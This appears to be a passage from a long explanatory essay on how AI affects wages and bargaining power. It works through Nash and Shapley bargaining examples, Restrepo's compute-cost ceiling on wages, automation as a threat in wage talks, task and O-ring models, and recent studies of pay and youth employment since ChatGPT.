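If there is a second weaker agent, identical to the first, and the stronger agent needs only one of them, the two weaker agents compete for the job. The stronger agent can make $90 alone, so under Nash's rule the first weaker agent was earning $7.50. The second currently makes $5, so it would accept $7. The first then offers to work for $6.50, and they keep undercutting each other until the pay falls to $5. The outside-option rule gives the same result. The stronger agent takes the whole surplus unless the two weaker ones bargain as a group.

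But this assumes that the stronger agent can compare their offers side by side. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* describes a seller with one item and two possible buyers, who value it at, say, $110 and $100. If both buyers hear the seller's price and can make offers at the same time, the item sells for about $100. If the seller has to telephone them one at a time, and neither can interrupt the other's call, the price is about $55, the same as if the second buyer didn't exist. The seller gains nothing by hanging up, because that only starts the same negotiation with the other buyer.

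A much weaker rival has little effect in either case. If one buyer values the item at $300 and the other at $100, the seller gets about $150 with or without the second buyer, who would never pay that much. Similarly, an AI that can do a worker's job only badly may not weaken her bargaining position.

AI services are closer to the case with simultaneous offers, because a buyer can send the same request to a dozen models and compare the prices. They can also be copied. The insurer's cheap model, for example, costs $0.02 to check a claim. If insurers pay $0.10 per claim, anyone who can run the model makes $0.08 on each one. Other firms then run their own copies and offer to check claims for $0.09, then $0.08, until the price is barely above $0.02.

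A copy of an AI agent can't bargain for more than its running cost by threatening to leave, because an identical copy will take its place. If it had to pay for its own hardware, it would have no savings and couldn't hold out for a better offer. High pay attracts newcomers to human occupations too, but much more slowly, so the people already there earn more in the meantime.

Econlib cites an estimate from Stanford's 2025 AI Index that the cost of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, fell 280-fold between 2022 and 2024. An agent whose pay was proportional to that cost would have lost more than 99% of its pay in those two years. A person doing the same task would have had to compete with the lower price.

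This argument assumes free entry, meaning that anyone can start a copy. If one company controls a model, it can run a million copies without letting any of them undercut the others. The price it can charge then depends on how good the rival models are. If chips are also scarce, starting new copies drives up their rent, which raises the running cost, and the money goes to whoever owns the hardware. So copying takes the surplus away from the copied agent but doesn't necessarily give it to the buyer.

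Copying the *stronger* agent can help the weaker one. Suppose two identical stronger agents can each make $70 alone, or $100 with the only weaker agent available. They bid against each other until the winner keeps $70 and the weaker agent gets $30, the most that either of them would pay. In a model by Rubinstein and Wolinsky, where buyers and sellers keep arriving and have to find each other, the split depends on the numbers on each side. With nine buyers for every seller and almost no delay between offers, the seller gets about 90% of the surplus. A person whose signature the law requires could therefore gain a lot from a large increase in the number of capable AIs, even if she were worse than them at everything else.

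### A ceiling set by the cost of computing

When automating the weaker agent's task cost $10 a day, no bargaining rule gave that agent more than $10. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) derives a similar limit on the wages of everyone in an economy with artificial general intelligence, by which Restrepo means the know-how to do any valuable work with enough computing power. Restrepo is an economist at Yale and sits on Anthropic's economic advisory council.

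Suppose that one more unit of computing power produces $4 of output wherever it is used, and that replicating an hour of work takes 3 units for bookkeeping and 20 for nursing. An hour of a bookkeeper's time then frees computing power that can produce $12 elsewhere, so the hour is worth $12 and no firm would pay more for it. For an hour of a nurse's time, the limit is $80. In general, a person's wage can't exceed the value of the computing power needed to replicate the most computing-intensive work they can do.

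Whether people's pay reaches the ceiling depends on the work they do. Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which need not. He suggests that energy and logistics might be bottlenecks, and that crafts and hospitality might be supplementary. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside AI and earn their computing equivalent. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than the ceiling because firms would automate it if it paid more.

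Wages in this model don't fall to zero. Noah Smith's case for well-paid human work depends on computing power staying valuable, and Restrepo gives conditions under which it does. Once AI can do all the bottleneck work, only computing power limits growth. The value of an additional unit of computing power falls during the transition, then settles at a positive level.

In the long run of Restrepo's model, wages would not change if every task came to need half as much computing power, because each unit of computing power would produce twice as much. A nurse would earn less, however, if nursing alone became easier to replicate. Econlib's article oversimplifies the result by treating it as a warning that wages will drop if computing becomes cheap enough.

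Restrepo even shows that total wages would be at least as high as before the technology arrived. A small group of workers could move to a zone without AI, produce as people did before, and make what they used to earn. If their combined wages in the AI economy were lower than that, the move would increase total output, which can't happen in an economy that already uses its resources as well as possible.

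This argument has gaps, which Restrepo partly acknowledges. It depends on computing power and human skill being the only scarce resources. If the AI-free zone also needs land, it has to outbid data centres, and wages could then fall, although wages and land rents together would not. The result also covers only the total, so some groups can lose a great deal. If a missing algorithm is the last barrier to automating an occupation, wages there drop suddenly when someone finds it.

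A stable wage can still become a tiny share of a growing economy. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs at most 10^18 operations per second, or about 10^28 for everyone alive, and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54. Labour's share of income then falls towards zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. Those owners are people and companies today, but AIs that owned their chips would receive the income instead.

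The result depends on the assumptions that AI can replicate all work at some finite cost, that computing power grows without limit, and that markets are competitive, so workers and computing power earn their marginal products. Restrepo includes therapy in the first assumption, arguing that enough computing power could make up for the lack of a "human touch".

The last assumption matters most here because it rules out bargaining. If a worker can choose among many employers, they bid her pay up to $10, the full cost of automating her task. If she has only one possible employer, she gets $7.50 under Nash's rule, or $5 if she also has an identical rival. Restrepo's limit is therefore best read as the most a worker can earn, unless a law or contract prevents the employer from replacing her.

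### Automation as a threat in wage talks

If the possibility of automation alone lowers pay, the effect should appear in wages before it appears in job losses. *Robots or Workers?* (Leduc and Liu, 2021) builds this idea into a model of the US labour market. A firm with an unfilled job can look for a worker, or it can install a robot if the cost is low enough. That option makes the unfilled job more valuable to the firm, so the firm loses less if it can't agree on pay with an applicant.

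In a boom, workers are hard to find, which pushes wages up, but automation also becomes more attractive, which holds wages down. Leduc and Liu fitted the model to quarterly US data from 1985 to 2018. Over that period, the number of vacancies per unemployed person fluctuated about 37 times as much as real wages. When they removed the option to automate, the model's ratio was only about 9.

The match with the actual figure of 37 does not test the theory, because they fitted the model to those data. The comparison shows how much of the pattern the model attributes to the threat. Wages in the model also follow Nash's rule, so any increase in the firm's fallback lowers pay. Under the outside-option rule, a threat too weak to be worth carrying out would not affect pay. The published version by Leduc and Liu (2024) adds that the mechanism is consistent with empirical evidence. The option to automate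 can also help workers, because it makes vacancies more valuable, so firms create more of them and fill some with people.

A more direct study, Arnoud's *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining* (2019), used US survey data on individual workers and an index of how easily each occupation could be automated. Wages were lower in occupations under greater threat, even where employers had not adopted the technology, and experience raised wages less. The effect was stronger where unions were stronger. A bargaining explanation would predict this, because unions win their members a share of the surplus, which the threat of automation can reduce. Workers who earn no more than their fallback have no such share to lose. But the study is unpublished, and occupations that are easy to automate may pay less for other reasons.

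The best evidence on recent AI comes from *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026). The paper compares US occupations in knowledge-intensive industries before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It scores each occupation by how many of its tasks a language model can do or speed up, and its estimates compare an occupation at the 90th percentile of this index with one at the 10th.

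| Outcome | Change in the more exposed occupation, relative to the less exposed one |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, official data, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Wages in job postings, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wages, 2026 | −10.8% |
| Share of workers moving directly to another job each year | −2.8 percentage points, over a quarter of the earlier rate |
| Employment | No detectable change |

The wage losses were largest in junior positions, at about 7.5%, including for people over 40 in those positions. The researchers found no significant effect for senior positions. They controlled for how suitable each occupation was for remote work and for shocks that hit whole industries or firms. The effect hasn't grown steadily. In the official data, the estimated wage gap was larger in 2024, at 6.7%, than in 2025.

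Lower pay with no drop in jobs resembles the example in which the weaker agent's pay fell and nobody automated anything. But the fall in job moves suggests a somewhat different cause. Workers seem to have fewer good places to go, so their fallback has worsened, whether or not the employer's has improved. Azar and colleagues also found that exposed workers' decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay, which suggests that employers can now pay them less without losing them. The study can't show how much of the decline in pay comes from threats to automate, because it measures which jobs AI could affect, not what employers did or said in negotiations.

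Other evidence on pay is mixed. Economists at the investment company Apollo found that, after 2023, real wages grew 6.7 percentage points less in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, according to Axios' *AI's real threat to jobs could be lower pay* (2026). The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that the adjustment has so far appeared mainly in employment rather than base pay. Some of its results use the same exposure index as Azar and colleagues, so the index probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Starting wages may react sooner than the base pay of existing employees, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Azar and colleagues also found a decline in the official data, which cover existing jobs.

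Even if employers use AI as a threat, its effect will depend on how much bargaining power workers already have. In *There Is Power in General Equilibrium*, Jacobo (2023) combined automation and wage bargaining in a model of the US economy since the Second World War. He concluded that the rise and later decline of workers' power was probably the main reason labour's share of income changed, although automation was also important. He inferred workers' power from the model instead of observing it, but its path broadly follows union membership, minimum wages and top tax rates.

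Jacobo's account, in which strong unions help workers, is compatible with Arnoud's finding that the threat of automation hurts workers more where unions are strong. Both can be true if unions raise their members' pay by more than the threat lowers it. Unionised workers would then take a larger pay cut from AI than other workers but could still earn more than them.

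## What happens to the value of one group's work when another group is replaced?

When one group of workers is replaced, the work of people who do a different step of the same job often becomes more valuable, because the step they depend on becomes cheaper and more plentiful. Work that the displaced workers could also do tends to lose value, because the people doing it face new competition.

### A firm that needs designs and checks

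Suppose a firm's output depends on how many product designs and safety checks it has:

output = √(designs × checks).

With 100 designs and 25 checks a day, output is 50. One more check would add about 1, but one more design would add only about 0.25, because checks are scarcer. If designers and checkers earn their marginal products, each group receives 25 in total.

Machines then replace the checkers and make 100 checks a day. Output rises to 100, and one more design or check is now worth 0.5. The designers' work has doubled in value, although they do the same work as before. The value of a check has halved, and the owner of the machines now receives the money for checking.

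The displaced checkers need other work. If they retrain and produce 25 designs a day, output rises further, but a design is then worth only about 0.45.

| | People check | Machines make 100 checks | Displaced checkers also add 25 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 50 | 100 | 112 |
| Value of one more design | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Value of one more check | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Original designers' pay | 25 | 50 | 45 |
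| Checkers' pay | 25 | 0 | 11 |
| Machine owner's income | 0 | 50 | 56 |

The designers are still much better off than at the start, while the former checkers earn less than half what they used to. The owner of the machines also gains from the retraining, because more designs make checks more valuable.

The designers gained because the machines made four times as many checks as people had. If the machines instead make only 25 checks, as people did, and the checkers again move into design, a design is worth about 0.22, less than the original 0.25. Output rises slightly, from 50 to 56, but the combined pay of the two human groups falls from 50 to 28. Designers would therefore have reason to welcome machines that make 100 checks and to resist machines that make only 25.

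Designs and checks are complements here. If they were perfect substitutes, customers could always use a fixed number of one in place of the other, and output might be 0.25 × designs + checks. Output would still start at 50, with each design worth 0.25 and each check worth 1. But when machines raise the number of checks to 100, a design is still worth 0.25, so the designers neither gain from the machines nor lose when the checkers start designing.

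If the designers and checkers are AIs, these gains and losses go to their owners today.

### How losses spread to other workers

Economists usually analyse these effects with the task model of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Restrepo (2023) reviews in *Automation*. The model divides production into many tasks that people or machines can do. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, use a version in which a firm gives a task to machines when they do more of it per dollar than people. If a person does 10 checks an hour for $30 and a machine does 4 for $8, the machine gets the task even though it is slower, because each of its checks costs $2 instead of $3.

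Automating a task has three effects. The people who did it lose work, which is the displacement effect. The firm's costs fall, so it produces more and needs more of every other task, which is the productivity effect. The displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere and push down pay there, which economists call a ripple. In the example with designs and checks, displacement cut the checkers' pay from 25 to 0, the productivity effect raised the designers' pay from 25 to 50, and the ripple lowered it to 45.

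The losses tend to come before the gains. Suppose a human check costs $3. When the cost of a machine check falls from $3.01 to $2.99, the firm switches and saves a cent per check, but the checkers lose all their work. Jones and Tonetti show that when automation is gradual, the switch adds nothing to productivity. The gains come later, because machines keep improving faster than people do. They estimate that machines have improved faster by at least 3 percentage points a year in the parts of the US economy they studied. At that pace, if wages and machine rents didn't change, a machine that initially cost the same as a person would cost a little over half as much as the person after 20 years.

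These later gains are large. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if US businesses had automated no more tasks after 1950, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87% lower. But they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to measure which tasks machines took over and when, and they themselves call this measurement "heroic".

When one group of workers is replaced, the effect on other groups depends on where the displaced workers can go. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) says that factory workers displaced by earlier machines could often move into coordination work, such as planning, scheduling and resolving conflicts between departments. Zhang argues that AI agents will mainly take over this work, which would close off that option. If so, more people would compete for the remaining jobs, and pay in those jobs would fall further than after earlier waves of automation. This is a forecast, because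 few factories use such agents yet. In a 2025 survey that Zhang cites, only 9.1% of the AI agent systems for industry came with evidence oriented towards real deployment.

The balance between the productivity and displacement effects can also change as machines take over more tasks. In the version of the task model that Imas and colleagues simulate, wages rise at first because people still do plenty of work that the productivity effect can make more valuable. Wages fall later, when people have so few tasks left that displacement dominates.

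### When the weakest step limits output

The square-root formula is forgiving, because enough checks can make up for any shortage of designs. In reality, a million safety checks are useless to a firm with nothing to check. Jones and Tonetti therefore assume that tasks are "weak links", so that output can never exceed what the scarcest task allows. With two tasks, one formula of this kind is

output = 1 / (1/designs + 1/checks).

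With 100 designs, output stays below 100 however many checks the firm has.

| Checks (with 100 designs) | Output | Value of one more design | Value of one more check | Designers' share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 20 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 100 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 900 | 90 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 90% |

Under the square-root formula, the designers always receive half of the output. Here, their share approaches 100% as checks become more plentiful. The last row has 36 times as many checks as the first, but together they earn only 9, compared with 16 in the first row. So an AI that is very easy to copy may earn its owner little money and make whoever does the next step rich.

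Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.4 to 0.5. This suggests that the economy works more like the weak-link formula above, which has an elasticity of 0.5, than the square-root formula, which has an elasticity of 1. But the estimate is for labour and capital as a whole, so it supports the assumption about individual tasks only indirectly.

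Similar models are called "O-ring" models, after the seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study production in which task qualities multiply, so one bad step spoils the whole product. In their model, a worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, she spends more time on the others and does them better.

Suppose an analyst has 8 hours for four parts of a report. The quality of each part equals the hours she spends on it, and the value of the report is the four qualities multiplied together. (The numbers are invented.)

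| Who does the work | Value of the report | What a ninth hour of her time would add |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst does all four parts | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 | about 10 |
| Machine does one part at quality 2 | about 38 | about 16 |
| Machine does one part at quality 1 | about 19 | about 8 |

The first machine is no better than the analyst at its step, but it more than doubles the value of the report because she can now spend 2 hours and 40 minutes on each of the other three steps. It also makes her time more valuable. The second machine is only half as good as she was. It is still worth using, but it makes an extra hour of her time worth less than before. So even when every step is essential, the people who do the remaining steps don't always gain.

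Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation. If tasks are complements, exposure scores that count tasks, like the one Azar and colleagues used, overstate displacement because they leave out how automating one task makes the others more valuable. Workers in two occupations with the same score could fare very differently if AI does everything except an essential step in one occupation and leaves people nothing essential to do in the other.

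Several things limit the gains of people at the bottleneck. Restrepo showed that pay for a task can't exceed the cost of replicating it with computing power. If the task is easy to learn, displaced workers will compete for it. The gains end once AI can do the task.

Machines could take a long time to take over the last weak links, the tasks that still limit output. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) points out that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, US growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern of automation. If the whole economy instead automated as fast as the computer industry has, growth would explode around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Jones and Tonetti describe these numbers as preliminary. Both scenarios extrapolate from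 past automation, so they would be too slow if AI learns the remaining tasks faster than earlier machines did.

High pay for the remaining jobs can also hide a collapse in workers' total income. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) gives conditions under which income per human job holds steady or grows without limit while the number of jobs shrinks towards zero. Suppose 100 people hold 100 jobs that each pay 1, and later only 2 jobs remain that each pay 10. Statistics that cover only people who still have jobs would show average pay rising tenfold, but total pay has fallen from 100 to 20. If all 100 people share the two jobs equally, each earns 0.2.

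### Juniors, seniors and coordinators

These models include different tasks, but the workers are often interchangeable. Members of real teams differ in ability, and replacing the weaker ones has quite different effects from replacing the stronger ones.

In many offices, juniors handle routine problems and pass the hard ones to a senior. Suppose five juniors each take on five problems an hour, solve three and pass on two. One senior can solve all ten that are passed on, so the team solves 25 problems an hour. If each problem is worth $10 and each junior earns $20 an hour, the senior keeps $150 an hour.

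If AI can do the juniors' job for $2 an hour each, the senior switches to AI and keeps $240. No human junior can then earn much more than $2 for the same work. Now suppose that AI can't do routine work on its own but can answer the hard questions, again for $2 an hour. The juniors no longer need the senior. They can share $248, which is almost $50 each. (Both results assume that a solved problem still sells for $10. Competition would probably lower that price and pass part of the gain to customers.)

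The economists Ide and Talamàs analyse hierarchies like this in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). They find that AI that can work on its own mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, while AI that can only give advice benefits the least knowledgeable. Restricting AI to giving advice would therefore help less knowledgeable workers, but it would also reduce the economy's output. They also find that basic autonomous AI takes over routine work and pushes people towards the hard problems, whereas advanced autonomous AI is more useful on the hard problems and pushes people back towards routine work.

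Agents differ in more than knowledge. When AI enters Imas and colleagues' small economy of coders, writers and coordinators, the coordinators may do better or worse than the specialists, depending on what the AI is good at. The wages below are multiples of the cost of running one copy of the AI, and anyone who doesn't work gets 0.25.

| AI's abilities | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---|---|
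| No AI | Earn 4.15 | Earn 2.41 |
| About as good as the average person | Earn 2.90 | Earn 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at coding and writing, but still limited at coordination | Earn 0.39 in teams of their own | Earn 0.48 working with AIs |
| Past the coordination threshold, but not better than the best people at every task | All keep their jobs | Some lose their jobs |
| Better than everyone at everything, and past the threshold | Keep jobs in a small niche market | Lose their jobs |

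Even an AI no better than the average person cuts wages by about a third or more, although nobody loses a job. Firms can copy it without limit, so they produce more and the price of their product falls. A given wage then buys more of that product, so living standards fall by less than wages do.

A second simulation follows the move of coordinators into AI teams more closely. It has ten units of skilled producers who coordinate badly, one unit of coordinators who produce little, and an AI that coordinates no better than the producers. As the AI becomes better at production, the coordinators leave the human teams and join AI teams, where they raise the output of increasingly capable AI copies. The producers lose their work, but wages fall for both groups, and the coordinators' wages merely stay above their outside option. Coordinators complement the AI copies inside a firm, but the growing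 supply of cheap output lowers the value of what the firm sells.

Imas and colleagues derive the wage a firm will pay a worker it could replace with a copy of an AI. The wage equals the cost of the copy, plus the value of the worker's advantage over the AI in some skills, minus the value of the worker's shortfall in others. Suppose a copy costs $10 an hour, and the firm values a point of coding skill at $2 and a point of coordination at $9. The firm will pay a coordinator who is 3 points worse than the AI at coding and 1 point better at coordination $10 − $6 + $9 = $13 an hour.

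If the AI improves by 2 points at coding, her work is worth only $9. But the firm may also reorganise and grow. If a point of coordination then becomes worth $14, her pay rises to $14. In one of the paper's simulations, a coordinator's wage rises for this reason until further progress in AI lowers it. If firms had kept the same size and mix of workers, her wage would have fallen from the start. So an estimate of AI's effect on pay that assumes firms won't change could get the direction wrong.

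The same approach gives a point at which people lose their jobs entirely. In another of the paper's examples, AI is twice as productive as a person at every task, and people won't work for less than 60% of the cost of an AI copy. On task skills alone, a person is worth 50% of a copy, so no firm would hire her. If the AI's coordination score is 0.80 and hers is 0.95, the formula adds about 14 percentage points to her value, and she gets the job. When the AI's score reaches about 0.88, her advantage adds only 10 points. If the AI improves any further, she loses the job even though she is still better at coordination, because her value falls below the 60% she requires.

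Job losses may be gradual when people and AI work in the same firm, because the firm can replace people bit by bit. When they work in separate firms, a small improvement can make the AI firms cheaper and put all the human firms out of business at once. In a version of the example where people demand higher pay, all twelve coders and writers have jobs until the AI's coordination score reaches about 0.85, and then none do. Employment figures might give little warning of such a change, because they would look healthy until the threshold.

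Zhang expects coordinators to be the main losers from AI, whereas Imas and colleagues think they may keep their jobs longer than producers. They disagree mostly about how well AI agents can coordinate. Both could be right at different times, since the coordinators in the model also lose their jobs once AI coordinates well enough. Early evidence doesn't clearly favour the human coordinator. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that startups built around AI employ 25% fewer people than similar startups, with roughly 15% lower shares of both entry-level workers and managers. This fits the model's prediction that better task skills let firms shrink, since smaller firms need fewer managers, but it still means less work for people who manage others.

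### Young and experienced workers since ChatGPT

If AI can do routine junior work on its own, juniors should lose and seniors should gain. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, the largest study of this question, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use payroll records from the company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million US employees each month. They rank occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI and compare employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, with June 2026.

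Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Among workers aged 35 to 49, employment in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

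Firms mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they had. The rate at which young workers left their jobs fell at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. A decline in hiring hurts people who haven't started their careers yet.

The pattern also depends on how people use AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where Claude mostly does tasks outright from those where it mostly assists a person. Doing tasks outright is associated with lower employment of young workers, a link that weakens with age and almost vanishes among the oldest workers. In occupations where Claude mostly assists, employment of workers over 40 is slightly higher. These findings fit the distinction between substitutes and complements better than they fit a general decline in office work. They also resemble Ide and Talamàs's result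 for autonomous AI, although the data don't show whether senior workers gained because firms replaced junior ones.

Other researchers dispute the cause. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates, which began to rise a few months before ChatGPT appeared. Remote work might also have made firms less willing to train beginners, and the pandemic disrupted young people's education. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect.

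| Occupations made comparable in | Estimated change in young workers' employment, most exposed fifth relative to least exposed fifth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 percentage points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 |
| Remote work | −15 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9 |
| All three | −8, not statistically distinguishable from zero |

Interest rates are a poor explanation here because occupations exposed to AI are generally less sensitive to them than other occupations, such as construction jobs. But the measure of sensitivity comes from data before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss some of the effect on office jobs.

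Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because controlling for it halves the estimate, from 18 points to 9. Something else may have hurt graduates, such as poorer schooling during the pandemic. But generative AI is also best at the written, standardised knowledge that colleges teach, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. The researchers treat the two figures as the ends of a range. They also found young workers losing ground in exposed occupations that few graduates enter, which education can't fully explain.

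The dispute over remote work stems partly from differences in the data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job postings, found that remote work explains much of the apparent link between AI and hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a lower share of juniors among new hires. The two studies also define "junior" differently, one by role and the other by age.

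Timing is another reason for doubt, because Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were already deteriorating before ChatGPT. In the payroll data, young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 percentage points on those in the least exposed early in the pandemic, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of that decline could simply be a reversal of the earlier gain. The other 17 are harder to explain this way, because they left young workers in the most exposed occupations below their relative position before the pandemic, and the decline continued for more than three years.

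The effect is also much smaller in a national survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations for the youngest workers was 13.2 percentage points in the payroll data but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The payroll sample contains more large firms and more AI-exposed jobs than the country as a whole, so its 19% figure probably shouldn't be applied to all young Americans. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite US government records that show a pattern by age and industry similar to the one in the payroll data, and the Stanford research institute SIEPR reports that other researchers found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in both the US and the UK.

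Azar and colleagues found lower pay in exposed occupations but no detectable change in employment. The employment result may conflict less than it seems to with the payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, because workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and a large fall in their employment could easily go undetected in an average over all ages. The two studies still disagree about pay, including starting pay, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no clear link between exposure and young workers' pay.

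In the payroll data, experienced workers in exposed jobs have kept their employment, but their base pay hasn't risen faster than other workers'. This doesn't fit easily with the theory that experienced workers are the new bottleneck, since a scarcer skill should earn more. Part of the gain might be in bonuses and shares, which the data leave out and which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations. Pay may also adjust slowly, or the gains and losses from automating different tasks may roughly cancel out.

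There is also little evidence that young people shut out of exposed occupations are crowding into other jobs. If they were, their employment in those jobs should have grown unusually fast. It grew by about 10%, well within the 5% to 16% range across age groups, and young workers' total employment fell by about 2%. Young people did not become more likely to switch from exposed to less exposed occupations either. Some may be studying for longer, looking for work or taking part-time jobs, none of which would appear in payroll records of full-time employees.

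## Which groups gain by bargaining together?

Two groups that work for the same employer generally gain by negotiating together rather than separately if the employer could manage with either group alone, and lose by it if the employer needs both. Whether one group should welcome or resist the other's replacement often depends on the same distinction.

The two-party bargaining rules don't settle how three parties split a surplus, because what each one adds depends on who else has already agreed. A common solution is the **Shapley value**, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. If the parties join a project one at a time, each adds some amount to the total when it joins. An agent's share is the average amount it adds over all possible orders of joining.

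Suppose a stronger AI, a group of clerks and a weaker AI can make $60 a day together. (The figure is invented, and today the AIs' shares would go to their owners.) The stronger AI can't do the job alone, and the other two can't do it without the stronger AI. It may need help from only one of them, or from both. Whoever joins and makes the job possible adds the whole $60.

| Order of joining | Who completes the team if either group is enough | Who completes the team if the job needs both |
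|---|---|---|
| Stronger AI, clerks, weaker AI | Clerks | Weaker AI |
| Stronger AI, weaker AI, clerks | Weaker AI | Clerks |
| Clerks, stronger AI, weaker AI | Stronger AI | Weaker AI |
| Weaker AI, stronger AI, clerks | Stronger AI | Clerks |
| Clerks, weaker AI, stronger AI | Stronger AI | Stronger AI |
| Weaker AI, clerks, stronger AI | Stronger AI | Stronger AI |

If the stronger AI needs only one of the two weaker groups to do the job, it completes the team in four of the six orders in which the parties can join, so it gets $40 and each weaker group gets $10. If the job needs both groups, each of the three parties completes the team in two orders and gets $20.

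If the clerks and the weaker AI bargain as one party, only two orders remain. The coalition comes last in one of them, so it gets $30 whether the job needs both groups or only one. They gain $10 by uniting if either group is enough, because separately they got $20 in total, but they lose $10 if the job needs both, because separately they got $40.

Two groups gain by bargaining together when either could do the job alone, because the stronger AI can no longer get better terms from one by threatening to use the other. When the job needs both groups, each can already block it alone, so bargaining together leaves them with one veto instead of two.

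Horn and Wolinsky (1988), in *Worker Substitutability and Patterns of Unionisation*, found the same pattern in a model of strategic negotiation. A firm negotiates with two groups of workers, who decide beforehand whether to organise jointly or separately. The groups form a joint union if they are substitutes in production and separate unions if they are complements.

Segal (2003), in *Collusion, Exclusion, and Inclusion in Random-Order Bargaining*, derived a more general condition for the Shapley value and similar rules. Two parties gain by uniting if the other players reduce the complementarity between the two, and lose if the other players increase it. Complementarity here means what the two parties add together minus the sum of what each would add alone.

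Without the stronger AI, the clerks and the weaker AI make nothing, so their complementarity is zero. If the stronger AI joins and the job needs only one of them, each would add $60 alone, but together they also add only $60, so their complementarity falls to −$60. If the job needs both, neither adds anything alone and together they add $60, so their complementarity rises to $60. With three players, the gain from uniting is one-sixth of the fall in complementarity, so the clerks and the weaker AI gain $10 by uniting in the first case and lose $10 in the second.

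Segal also splits a merger into the right to keep the partner's work from others (exclusion) and the right to use that work oneself (inclusion). When either group alone is enough, the whole $10 gain comes from exclusion. The clerks and the weaker AI can therefore get the full gain without pooling their work, as long as one of them can't work without the other.

### Who wants another group replaced?

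Suppose the stronger AI learns to do the weaker AI's task at no cost. If the job needs both tasks, the clerks now share the $60 with one party instead of two. Their pay rises from $20 to $30, so they have reason to support the replacement. The designers in the earlier example gained because machines made more checks than people had, but the clerks gain even though output stays the same.

If either task is enough, the stronger AI can now do the job alone, and the clerks' pay falls from $10 to $0. The clerks have reason to resist, although their own task hasn't changed.

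Most groups fall somewhere between these extremes, because an employer can often get part of the job done with only one of them.

| What the stronger AI makes with only one group | Pay of each group if separate | Combined pay if separate | Combined pay if united | Clerks' pay after the weaker AI's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $20 | $40 | $30 | $30 |
| $30 | $15 | $30 | $30 | $15 |
| $45 | $12.50 | $25 | $30 | $7.50 |
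| $60 | $10 | $20 | $30 | $0 |

The break-even point is half the total, so if the stronger AI can make more than $30 with only one group, the two groups should unite and the clerks should oppose the weaker AI's replacement. The two groups' combined gain from uniting equals the clerks' loss from the replacement. In the third row, both amounts are $5. They are equal because the replacement affects the clerks just as a merger between the two AIs would, and under the Shapley value any two of three players gain or lose the same amount by merging.

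The stronger AI's owner has an incentive to replace the weaker AI even if this produces nothing extra. When the job needs both groups, the replacement raises the owner's share from $20 to $30, so the owner would pay up to $10 a day for it. A coalition would remove this incentive, because the stronger AI would still need the clerks and the coalition would still get $30. Complements who expect one of them to be replaced might therefore unite as insurance, although this costs them $10 a day in the meantime.

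Uniting has the opposite effect on substitutes. The stronger AI's owner gains $20 a day by becoming able to do the job alone if the two groups bargain separately, and $30 if they bargain together. A successful union may therefore speed up the automation that threatens its members.

Helping to get rid of the weaker AI also gives the stronger AI's owner more reason to replace the clerks. While the job needs both groups, the owner would gain $10 a day by replacing the clerks. Once the weaker AI is gone, the owner would gain $30. The clerks earn an extra $10 a day until they are replaced. If keeping the weaker AI would have saved their jobs, they then lose the $20 a day they would have earned, so they need two days of higher pay to make up for each day without pay.

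### People, copies and rival providers

A shared threat from stronger AIs doesn't by itself give people and weaker AIs a reason to bargain together. In the insurance example, clerks and a cheap model both check receipts, so they are substitutes and could gain from a joint deal. A manager who approves the model's checks is its complement. She would do better if the insurer could produce those checks itself but still needed her approval.

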